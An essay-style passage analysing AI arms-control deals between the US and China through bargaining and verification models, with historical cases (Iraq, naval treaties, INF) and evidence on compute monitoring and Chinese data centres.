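In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring limits how long a pause can last. Inspection can also harm the state being inspected, because inspectors may learn how to attack it or copy its technology. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this risk is the main obstacle to arms control.

In the model, one state may arm in secret, and another can respond with war, sanctions or weapons of its own. The first state chooses whether to allow inspections. If it doesn't, the second has to rely on satellites, spies and intercepted messages. For AI, suppose the follower may secretly break a capability limit and the leader wants to be sure it doesn't.

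### How much the leader needs to see

A deal without inspectors is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

- λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds within one period.
- τ is the chance that the leader detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, which is the most the leader can offer the follower for complying.
- G is how much more the follower gets after arming successfully than after the leader has caught it and ended the deal.
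- k is the cost of trying to arm for one period.
- δ measures patience, as in Rubinstein's model.

The right side is the follower's expected gain from one attempt, and the left side is its expected loss. The follower forfeits the surplus if the leader detects the attempt, and also if the attempt succeeds, because everyone in the model can see a success.

In the worked example, the race is worth 48 to the leader and 32 to the follower, and the surplus is 20. Suppose an attempt costs 1, a successful breakout would raise the follower's payoff by 60, to 92, and discounting is negligible (δ ≈ 1). If arming succeeds with probability 0.1 per period, an attempt has an expected gain of 0.1 × 60 − 1 = 5. The deal then requires 20 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) to be at least 5, so the leader must have at least a 17 percent chance of detecting the attempt. If the probability of success is 0.2, the expected gain is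 11 and the required chance of detection rises to about 44 percent, so a state that can arm faster has to accept closer inspection.

| Chance that arming succeeds in a period | Detection needed in the example | If the gain from arming is 30 | If the surplus is 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | none | 3% |
| 20% | 44% | 6% | 9% |
| 30% | 79% | 14% | 18% |

The third column shows why some limits need less inspection than others. Coe and Vaynman point out that a state with good nuclear technology needs less watching under a limit of a hundred warheads than under a complete ban, because a few extra warheads matter less when both sides already have many.

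As in Gan's model, detection can deter cheating even if cheating would sometimes succeed. At the 17 percent level, a follower that kept trying would have a 40 percent chance of succeeding before the leader caught it. On average it would gain 24 and lose 4, for a net of 20, the same as it would get by complying.

The 17 percent figure also assumes that the leader gives the follower the whole surplus. If the two states split it equally, as under Nash's rule, the follower has only 10 to lose and the leader needs a 44 percent chance of detection. A leader that keeps more of the surplus therefore has to inspect more closely.

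If both states can cheat, as the United States and China can, the surplus has to deter both from cheating. Coe and Vaynman cover this case in an appendix. Suppose the leader could gain 40 from a breakout of its own, at the same cost and speed. With a surplus of 20, each state must then have at least a 33 percent chance of detecting the other's attempts when the chance of success is 0.1. When the chance of success is 0.2, each needs an 88 percent chance of detection.

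### How much the follower can afford to show

If satellites and spies cannot monitor compliance well enough, the follower can admit inspectors. This raises τ, but it may also improve the leader's prospects in a conflict, because inspectors might find weak points in the follower's defences, recruit informants or identify targets for an attack.

The leader will keep the deal only if it is worth at least as much as a conflict fought with this new knowledge. Call the value of that conflict W. The follower has an alternative too. It can expel the inspectors and then arm openly, which alerts the leader at once but keeps it from attacking while the follower is exposed. If arming succeeds, the follower gets 92. If it fails, the follower is back to 32. Both states can be satisfied only if these two alternatives add up to no more than the whole stake:

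W + 92λ + 32(1 − λ) − 1 ≤ 100.

W can be at most 63 when λ is 0.1 and at most 57 when λ is 0.2. The leader expects 48 without inspections, so the deal holds only if inspections improve its position by no more than 15 in the slower case and 9 in the faster one. If they improve it by more, the leader would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal, and the follower, foreseeing this, refuses to let the inspectors in.

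A deal must therefore reveal enough to deter the follower from cheating, but not so much that the leader is tempted to attack. The next table assumes that the leader would detect nothing without inspectors, and that each ten-percentage-point increase in detection improves the leader's conflict payoff by either 1 or 2, at the follower's expense. The shift in payoffs slightly raises the minimum level of detection needed, because an exposed follower has more to gain from arming.

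| Chance that arming succeeds in a period | Leader's military gain per ten points of detection | Least detection that deters cheating | Most detection the follower can accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 18% | 100% |
| 10% | 2 | 19% | 75% |
| 20% | 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 2 | 58% | 45% |

In the last row, no level of inspection works. A level high enough to deter the follower from cheating would also make the leader break the deal, and any level the follower could safely accept would be too low to deter it. The two states race even though a surplus of 20 is available.

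If inspections revealed nothing of military use, the leader's conflict payoff would stay at 48 and the follower could allow as much inspection as necessary. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal then always exists, however strong the temptation to cheat, and that detection never has to be perfect. With perfect inspection, a follower that broke the deal would arm as fast as it would have without one, and the leader would notice at once and respond just as well. Neither would be militarily worse off for having signed, and both would avoid the costs of the race while the deal lasted.

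This result depends on short periods. If the follower in the example had more than a 35 percent chance of arming successfully before the leader could react, it would cheat even if detection were certain. Coe and Vaynman rule this out by assuming that the follower makes only modest progress in a single period, which would be a poor assumption for a breakout that took hours. They also assume that keeping the deal doesn't weaken the leader's response, but a leader that has paused its AI programme may need months to restart it.

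An earlier model shows why unobserved arming is dangerous. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, argue that most large and rapid shifts in strength come from a state's decision to invest in its military, not from economic growth that happens anyway. If a rival can observe that decision perfectly, its threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace holds. If the rival may miss it, the state may be tempted to arm secretly and present the result as a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

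Coe and Vaynman argue that a suspected state resists full inspection because the inspecting state faces a commitment problem and can't promise to ignore what it learns. In their model, private information about arming is therefore not enough to cause a war or an arms race, and the information stays private only because revealing it is dangerous.

### Iraq, battleships and missiles

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq and the United States could both have gained from a deal in which Iraq proved that it had disarmed and the United States lifted its sanctions. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, yet it kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, who draw heavily on work by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to the danger that inspections posed to Saddam Hussein. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate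 with coup plotters. Inspectors wanted to enter presidential palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam lived in them. They also wanted access to the Special Security Office, which had concealed the weapons programmes but also protected Saddam. In captured recordings, he and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had something to hide. Debs and Monteiro had argued that inspections could not prove that Iraq had no programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors could have proved it, since the Iraq Survey Group did so at modest cost after the 2003 invasion. But by then the regime had fallen and could no longer refuse access. Proof of disarmament also might not have satisfied Washington, which was trying to overthrow Saddam.

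The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 capped large warships without providing for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers were enough to check compliance. Limits on aircraft and armies failed because a factory for civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers and conscription could rapidly expand an army. Inspections would have helped, as the Allies had found when they supervised Germany's disarmament after 1919.

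But Britain refused to admit inspectors. Its stocks of war material had run so low that the navy minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government feared that if inspections revealed this, France would stop believing in British guarantees against a German attack. A government might similarly refuse AI inspections to hide that it is further behind than its rival or its allies think.

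In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers with extensive inspections. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and American officials privately doubted that the United States could accept Soviet inspectors either. SALT I succeeded in 1972 without inspectors, a change that Coe and Vaynman, like Fearon, attribute to better satellites. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines but not the missiles inside, so the two sides limited launchers instead of missiles.

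In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) explain the same success differently. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. By the early 1970s, its military missiles stood in silos and looked quite different from its space rockets, so the Americans could tell them apart for reasons that had little to do with satellites. The Soviet Union also had fewer weapons than the United States in 1964, and a freeze would have made that permanent. It is therefore hard to say how much of the change was due to satellites, but both explanations support the point that easier detection made a deal possible.

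The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) is the best evidence that better-designed inspections can rescue a deal. It banned missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. The United States demanded inspections at any time and in any place, until officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in American factories. Critics called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant.

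The negotiators then narrowed the inspections so that inspectors could tell whether a missile was banned but learn little else about it. The Soviet Union made the banned SS-20 missile in the same factory as the permitted SS-25, and the two had identical first stages. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner for the factory gate that measured the second stage without anyone opening the container. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes another device that distinguished the two missiles by the neutrons they gave off.

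Soviet leaders also came to see inspections as less risky. They concluded that their generals resisted inspections largely to hide waste and disorder, and that revealing these would be embarrassing but would hardly affect the balance of power. This makes the case a weaker test of inspection technology, because Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power between the two rounds of talks and wanted agreements for other reasons too.

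Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, adjusted for inflation. That figure measures the size of the arms races, not how much of the spending was caused by fear of inspections. They chose the cases for their variety, and the documents show convincingly that officials worried about this conflict in very different circumstances, but it is harder to establish how often it was decisive.

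### What outsiders can count in AI

Coe and Vaynman compare two possible nuclear bans. Inspectors can check a ban on making bomb material at a few large plants, where production is slow and hard to disguise. To check a ban on turning the material into weapons, they would have to visit many military bases, because the work is small, quick and easy to pass off as ordinary explosives testing. A limit on large training runs resembles the first ban, and a limit on military uses of AI resembles the second.

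| Object of the limit | What outsiders can measure | What inspectors might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | size, power supply and heat | weak points for sabotage |
| Chips | number and movements | customers and details of the hardware |
| Training runs | amount of computation | training data and methods |
| Model weights | almost nothing | the model itself, if they can copy it |
| Algorithms | almost nothing | ideas that a rival can use at once |
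| Military uses | little before a war | plans and weaknesses of the armed forces |

Checking compliance conflicts with keeping secrets more sharply for AI than it did for missiles. Inspectors in a missile factory might discover other secrets nearby, but inspectors in an AI laboratory would most like to examine the things that give the owner its advantage, such as a model's weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. A leader would worry about a follower stealing its methods, while a follower would worry more about sabotage.

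Even data centres have this problem. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) note that a balance based on threats of sabotage requires states to have considerable visibility into each other's AI projects and to be able to disrupt them. They think both conditions probably hold as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips. The same visibility would help states check compliance with a capability limit. But satellites already show where the largest data centres are, so inspectors would add to the danger of sabotage mainly by learning about their power supply, cooling and security.

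Vaynman and Volpe use two properties to explain which technologies states can limit. One is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The other is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how much else inspectors would see. They classified 24 technologies by these properties. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish, since a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, but the technology has few uses. States could therefore let inspectors into their nuclear plants without revealing much about the rest of their armed forces.

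Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies that are widely used and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. They include cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970, and found almost no agreements to limit them. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. The Soviet Union wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons, because a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections to settle such questions could reveal too much.

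Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. Only access to a system's inner workings would reveal whether it has a military purpose, and the same kind of system will run in weapons, factories and offices. They suggest restricting what states do with AI instead of what AI they possess. But other states could then respond only after the harm had occurred, which is little help if a breakout could decide the race. The US–China understanding on human involvement in military decisions is a rule of this kind, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether either country had broken it.

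Their pessimism applies most clearly to limits on military AI. A ceiling on all frontier training doesn't require inspectors to tell military models from civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could similarly have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, which would have been easy to check but ruinous for the economy. A broad AI limit is less extreme, but states would still lose some civilian benefits. If the two states in the worked example give up benefits worth 5, the surplus falls to 15 and, with λ at 0.1, the leader needs a 26 percent chance of detection instead of 17 percent. If they give up 15, the surplus falls to 5 and the leader has to detect every attempt.

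Vaynman and Volpe's data also provide little evidence about chips themselves, because the two researchers left out components like microprocessors and the factories that make them. They note that no international agreement has limited the technologies they excluded. Chips may be easier to count than weapons in the dead zone, but no treaty has tested this.

### The state of verification methods

The most mature proposals involve monitoring chips from a distance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of data centre gates as highly feasible within two years, and cites the START treaty as a precedent. Inspectors could also install their own cameras inside, pointed at the chips, to check that nobody removes, adds or modifies any. Most data centres already have fences and cameras, so the new step would be sharing the footage.

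Gates and cameras show that the chips are still there but not what they are computing. Scher and colleagues would also measure power, heat and network traffic, which give some clues without access to the models. This works less well in a data centre that mixes old and new chips, or AI chips and ordinary ones. If inspectors still couldn't tell whether chips were doing forbidden work, the draft treaty would require the owner to switch them off. That would solve the inspection problem without revealing secrets, but the economy would lose the use of those chips.

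Inspectors may sometimes need to visit computing clusters in person. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that they visit only the largest clusters and examine randomly chosen chips or racks for signs that someone has tampered with the remote monitoring equipment. The proposal is partly a response to the American pharmaceutical industry's lobbying in the 1990s against a biological weapons verification protocol, which the industry feared would expose its trade secrets.

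A more ambitious approach would let a state prove what its chips have done without revealing the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews several versions. In one, a developer keeps records of a training run, and inspectors compare them with logs from a sample of chips. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would be ideal, but they take far too much computation for large training runs. One alternative is to repeat parts of the run on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Another is a guarantee processor, a small device next to the AI chip that records how much computation the chip does and which data it uses. The device erases its secret keys if someone tries to open it. It could also show that the chip had not done certain things, by accounting for all the chip's computation.

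*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how to check one piece of training at a time. The developer records hashes (short digital fingerprints) of the model at many stages. The checker loads a few layers and a few training steps into a sealed part of a processor, confirms that they match the hashes, and recomputes the steps. Computers can round the same calculation slightly differently, so the method accepts results within a set tolerance. If the tolerance is too strict, a state that complied may fail the test. Coe and Vaynman note that the more often a state risks punishment despite complying, the harder it is to sustain a deal.

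Cryptographic methods that need less computation are also improving. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) checks sampled paths through a model's computation instead of proving all of it, so it produces proofs much faster than a leading earlier method. But it can't yet rule out every forgery by a determined cheat, and its proofs may expose some of the model's internal values or parameters. Hiding these is planned for later work. The method also covers only the running of finished models, not their training, so it could at best help show that permitted chips are doing permitted work.

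All these methods depend on equipment, and China and the United States would each have reason to distrust a sealed processor designed in the other country. Open designs that both sides can examine would help, but the two sides would also have to check that the finished chips match the designs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by fingerprinting all data entering and leaving a cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust.

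If such methods worked, inspectors could detect violations at the same rate while learning less. In the earlier table, halving the leader's military gain makes a deal possible in the case that had none, at any detection rate between 50 and 90 percent. The INF scanner probably had this kind of effect. A test of whether a training run stayed below 10²⁴ operations would resemble the scanner, because the answer is yes or no. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* cautions that no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will be harmful. A treaty can avoid that question by limiting computation, but only as long as computation remains a reasonable guide to danger.

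Privacy-preserving checks do not cover chips that a state has not declared. A state that cheats will do so where detection is weakest, so even a 90 percent chance of catching violations in declared data centres is of little use if the chance in hidden ones is only 20 percent. The leader would still have to search for hidden sites, perhaps at military bases, and would meet the same resistance that inspectors met at Saddam's palaces.

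Counting chips makes this problem smaller, though. If most chips are in declared data centres, a secret project has few to use and progresses slowly. In the example, if hiding the project cuts its chance of success per period from 0.2 to 0.1, a 20 percent chance of detection is just enough. The leader can then accept weak detection at hidden sites and concentrate on making sure that few chips are missing. This is probably the best hope for a limit on computing power. A ban on AI research would be much harder to check, because researchers can test many ideas with modest equipment, and an inspector who understood the work well enough to judge it could also take the ideas back to their own side. Publishing detailed checks is also risky. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* acknowledges that they could serve as a guide for evaders.

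Some governments and companies are considering much closer access within their own countries. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed that an independent evaluator work inside each laboratory, with continuing access to training. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that Chinese regulators can already inspect the training data and algorithms behind public AI services, but that no outside evaluator has a permanent place in the laboratories. Neither state is likely to give foreign inspectors such access, because they would see almost everything. Domestic evaluators could see as much without the same risk of espionage, but the other state would have to trust their reports.

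Chinese and Western researchers have begun to work on the problem together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The researchers report that the methods vary in maturity and call for both sides to develop them in ways that each can trust. Governments have been less ambitious. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the November talks were also meant to cover sharing test methods for advanced systems. Shared tests could give the two sides some practice in checking each other's claims, but they don't require either state to open its data centres.

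## Bargaining when capabilities cannot be observed

Inspectors can check a limit only after two states have agreed to one. Before that, each state has to decide what to offer or accept without knowing exactly how strong its rival is. This uncertainty can prevent a deal even if both sides would keep it.

### An offer to a rival of unknown strength

In the worked example, the leader knew that the follower would prevail with probability 0.4. Suppose instead that the follower's chance is either 0.4 or 0.6, and that only the follower knows which. A conflict is then worth 32 to a weak follower and 48 to a strong one. The leader makes one final offer, as in a model that Fearon developed in the early 1990s, and has two sensible choices:

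- It can offer 48. The follower accepts whether it is weak or strong, and the leader keeps 52.
- It can offer 32. A weak follower accepts, and the leader keeps 68. A strong follower refuses, and the leader gets 32 from the conflict.

If q is the leader's confidence that the follower is weak, the low offer is better when 68q + 32(1 − q) is greater than 52, that is, when q exceeds five ninths. A leader that is 70 percent confident expects 57.2 from the low offer, so it makes that offer even though talks will fail three times in ten. The leader accepts this risk for the chance of better terms, so a failure does not mean that it miscalculated.

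The leader gambles less when a conflict would destroy more.

| Part of the stake that conflict destroys | Confidence needed for the low offer | Greatest risk of failure the leader accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 79% |
| 20% | 56% | 44% |
| 25% | 63% | 38% |
| 75% | 94% | 6% |

Modest doubt about a rival's strength need not prevent a deal, but greater doubt can. If the follower's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, rather than only at one of the two extremes, the leader's best offer is 48 and talks never fail. The follower's possible payoffs from conflict then span 16, which is less than the surplus of 20. If the range is instead 0.3 to 0.7, the payoffs span 32, the leader's best offer is 44, and the follower refuses it 37.5 percent of the time.

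### Why a state cannot simply say how strong it is

A weak follower gets 48 instead of 32 if the leader believes it is strong. It would therefore claim to be strong, so the leader has no reason to believe any follower that makes this claim. This is why Fearon combines private information with an incentive to misrepresent it. Without that incentive, the two sides could share what they know. He cites a result by the mathematician Robert Aumann implying that two rational states can't openly "agree to disagree" about who would win a war. A lasting disagreement needs either hidden information or the kind of stubborn optimism that Yildiz models.

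Talk can sometimes help. Fearon notes that it can show a willingness to negotiate seriously, and that states which deal with each other often enough may want to protect a reputation for honesty. An AI race that ends within a few years gives states few chances to build such a reputation.

Letting the follower make the final offer doesn't solve the problem. A strong follower would demand 68, which leaves the leader the 32 it expects from fighting a strong rival. A weak follower should get at most 52, but it would also like to demand 68. The leader can discourage this bluff only by refusing the higher demand at least four times in nine, so that a bluffing follower averages no more than the 52 it could get honestly. But a follower that really is strong then ends up in a conflict almost half the time.

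A strong follower could demonstrate its strength instead of just asserting it. If it then got half the surplus, as under Nash's rule, it would receive 58 instead of the 48 it can expect from a conflict. But the demonstration might also teach the leader how to copy or counter the follower's system. If that lowered the follower's chance of prevailing from 0.6 to less than 0.475, the follower would get less than 48 and would have done better not to demonstrate its strength.

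Fearon's historical example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Many Russians held the Japanese military in contempt, which the historian Ian Nish thinks may have resulted from Japan's deliberate secrecy. The British, who had recently become Japan's allies, judged its military more accurately. Japan might have got better terms by showing its strength, but that would also have warned Russia. The Japanese themselves were not very confident. As they decided on war, their navy asked for a two-week delay to improve its odds at sea.

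### How information changes the danger of a race

Secrecy also affects how recklessly states race without a deal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* by extending a model from Armstrong and colleagues. In that model, a state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and the winner's safety level is the probability that its technology works. Each of two states has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. A disaster gives both states 0, a safe win is worth 1, and losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − η, where η is enmity.

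In the original model, the state with the better performance always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. A state whose performance is ahead by k wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−mk)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins about 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, and more than 99 percent if m is 50. A race with a high m is a decisive race.

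The model compares three situations. Capabilities may be unknown, so that a state doesn't even know its own. They may be private, so that each state knows only its own. Or they may be public. If any lead, however small, is enough to win, the states choose these safety levels, up to a maximum of 1:

- unknown capabilities: μ / 2η for both states
- private capabilities: x / (1 + η) for a state with capability x
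- public capabilities: Δ / η for the leader, where Δ is its lead in capability, and a fraction 1 − η of that for the follower

The table shows the resulting risk of disaster.

| Range of capabilities (μ) | Enmity (η) | Unknown | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

When capabilities are private, weak states take the most risk because they expect their rival to be ahead. A disaster is likely when both are weak, since even the winner has then neglected safety. When capabilities are public, a disaster is likely when the two states are close in capability. At enmity 1, a known gap of 0.1 leads to disaster 90 percent of the time, a gap of 0.5 leads to disaster half the time, and a gap of 1 or more is safe. Revealing capabilities therefore reduces the risk when rivals are unequal and raises it when they are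 close. Public information does worse in the last row because, when capabilities vary widely, two states are much more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak.

Public capabilities become safer as luck matters more. In one example, with μ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public capabilities are the most dangerous case when m is above 6, and private capabilities are the most dangerous when m is below 6, where luck matters more. Rivals that know they are close gain much less from cutting corners on safety once a small lead no longer decides the race, so they quickly become more careful. A state that knows only that it is weak changes its behaviour more slowly. If the outcome is almost pure luck, everyone chooses full safety.

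It is hard to say how decisive an AI race would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to see a race as more decisive when they are more certain of what their research will achieve. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from a pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more certain, and the United States later tested its bomb even though the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere. By this reasoning, the more predictably extra computing power improves AI, the more dangerous it is for close rivals to know that they are close.

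The danger is even greater if the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, as they could in AI. When capabilities are unknown, the risk in the second row of the table rises from 50 to 75 percent if both states' safety levels matter equally. This is because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

Emery-Xu and colleagues don't let the states negotiate in their model, and they doubt that bargaining over shares suits a race with such a large prize, but their results help show what a deal would save. In a perfectly decisive race at enmity 1, with the prize scaled to 100, a known gap of 0.1 gives the leader an expected payoff of 10 and the follower nothing. A limit that removed the danger would save the other 90. If the gap were 1 or more, the leader would win safely and a limit would save nothing. So when rivals learn that they are close, the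 race becomes more dangerous, but they also have more reason to stop it, provided they can reach a deal before one of them cuts corners on safety.

The paper's best historical example is the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In the model, proof of a large lead could have persuaded the United States to compete less. But the Soviet Union offered no proof, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of missiles by 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Sputnik, launched the same year as Khrushchev's boast, did publicly prove a Soviet lead, but only a slight one. The United States gave its own satellite programme priority and launched a satellite four months later.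 South Africa, by contrast, hid its nuclear programme and built six weapons without starting a race.

These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because they aren't a random sample and the main danger in the missile race was war, not a failed deployment. The American reaction to Khrushchev also shows that governments may act on claims they can't check, even though under the bargaining model they should ignore such claims.

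### What a government knows about its own AI

The bargaining example assumes that the follower knows its own strength. With AI, this is doubtful even for the leader, the United States, because private companies build its systems. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that most information about the technology and its risks has come from these companies.

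Their best models may also be secret. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data for the assessment that found its models improving about twice as fast as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the data included three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. With these included, Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who saw only the public models could have concluded that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

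METR's overall estimate is less precise than the benchmark figure. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. A competitor that kept to the old pace for a year would therefore fall behind by between four months and two years of progress at that pace. That range is wide compared with the American lead, which negotiators usually put at six to nine months. The estimate also covers only one company and tasks that are easy to score.

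Anthropic was also unsure how much AI was speeding up its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet doubled the speed of research. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below a factor of two and considered this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish later said that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much.

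Better tests would help, but existing ones are becoming too easy for the models. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated. Models score so close to the maximum that the tests cannot tell them apart or show how much more capable they are than the tests require. Kinniment and colleagues also warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Staff surveys are not an adequate substitute for tests. Anthropic employees who used the strongest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic report, had already found that a survey of this kind provided little evidence, partly because few people took part and such answers are hard to calibrate.

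Even a perfect test score wouldn't reveal a state's chance of prevailing, which depends partly on what the model could do against another country's forces. In his essay for the 2025 collection on the AGI race, Fearon doubted that anyone could realistically test an attack on a rival's nuclear weapons. Because scores don't fully measure strength, a state can still fear a rival whose models score lower. Qian finds that many Americans worry about a hidden Chinese advantage, although evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind over the past year. In the bargaining example, a leader that suspects its rival has hidden strength should make a more generous offer. But the people Qian spoke to in Washington concluded that the United States should first get further ahead.

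### Proving strength without giving away the method

METR's assessment also shows how a company can reveal a conclusion while hiding the evidence for it. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether the findings relied on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said the redactions withheld information that could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap.

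A strong state faces the same problem when it wants to prove its strength, because the most convincing evidence is often the most useful to its rival. A go-between that sees the evidence and publishes only its verdict can limit what the rival learns. But METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine them. Beijing would have to trust an American nonprofit's judgement about evidence that an American company chose to withhold. A group with Chinese and American members might be more convincing, but each government would have to show its secrets to people from the other side.

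### What satellites can show

Hardware is easier to judge from outside. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images and public sources to estimate the computing power of a large Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They started with the cooling equipment, because the type, size and number of cooling units indicate how much heat a building can remove, and so how much power its computers can use. They left out one zone whose buildings looked nearly identical to the others but had far fewer cooling towers. The four remaining AI buildings could support about 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Checks based on the electrical substation and the backup generators gave 304 and 230 megawatts, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

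The next step was to find out which buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists signs such as water vapour above cooling towers, cars parked outside, and coloured traces in the images that show turning fans. Three of the four buildings were in use. Cottier and Bye then worked out which chips were inside, using estimates of Huawei's sales and an assumed four-month delay between sale and use. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s.

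Their 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, so the upper figure is almost four times the lower one. But the campus has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and even the top of the interval is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that this campus doesn't rival the largest American one, even though they don't know its size very accurately.

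Official figures don't help much. El Español's *China 'coloniza' Mongolia con centros de datos y tecnología punta* (2026) reports that the authorities put installed computing power at about 150,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) for the whole Horinger development area, which has 62 data-centre projects at various stages. Epoch AI estimates about 160,000 petaflops for Huawei's campus alone, counting operations on 8-bit numbers. Both figures could be right, because the official one comes without a stated precision and may count operations on longer numbers, which chips perform more slowly.

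Observing one campus also reveals little about a country's AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that its database covers 44 percent of the world's AI computing power, across 86 sites. Satellite images can't show which models the chips train or how good the algorithms are. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power without requiring suppliers to identify their customers.

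Partial evidence like this can make a deal less likely. If the leader in the bargaining example thinks the follower is equally likely to be weak or strong, it makes the safe offer of 48 and talks succeed. A report that is right 60 percent of the time will indicate weakness half the time, raising the leader's confidence that the follower is weak to 60 percent. This is just enough for the leader to make the low offer, which a strong follower refuses, so the overall risk of failure rises from zero to 20 percent. With a report that is right 90 percent of the time, the risk is 5 percent, and it falls to zero only if the report is always right.

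The report helps a leader more if it is already confident that the follower is weak. If the leader starts out 70 percent sure of this, a report that is right 90 percent of the time cuts the risk of failure from 30 percent to 3 percent, mostly because the leader will usually find out if the follower is strong. Many American officials probably start out with similar confidence in their lead, so good intelligence about Chinese computing power could make them less likely to offer too little.

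### When neither side knows

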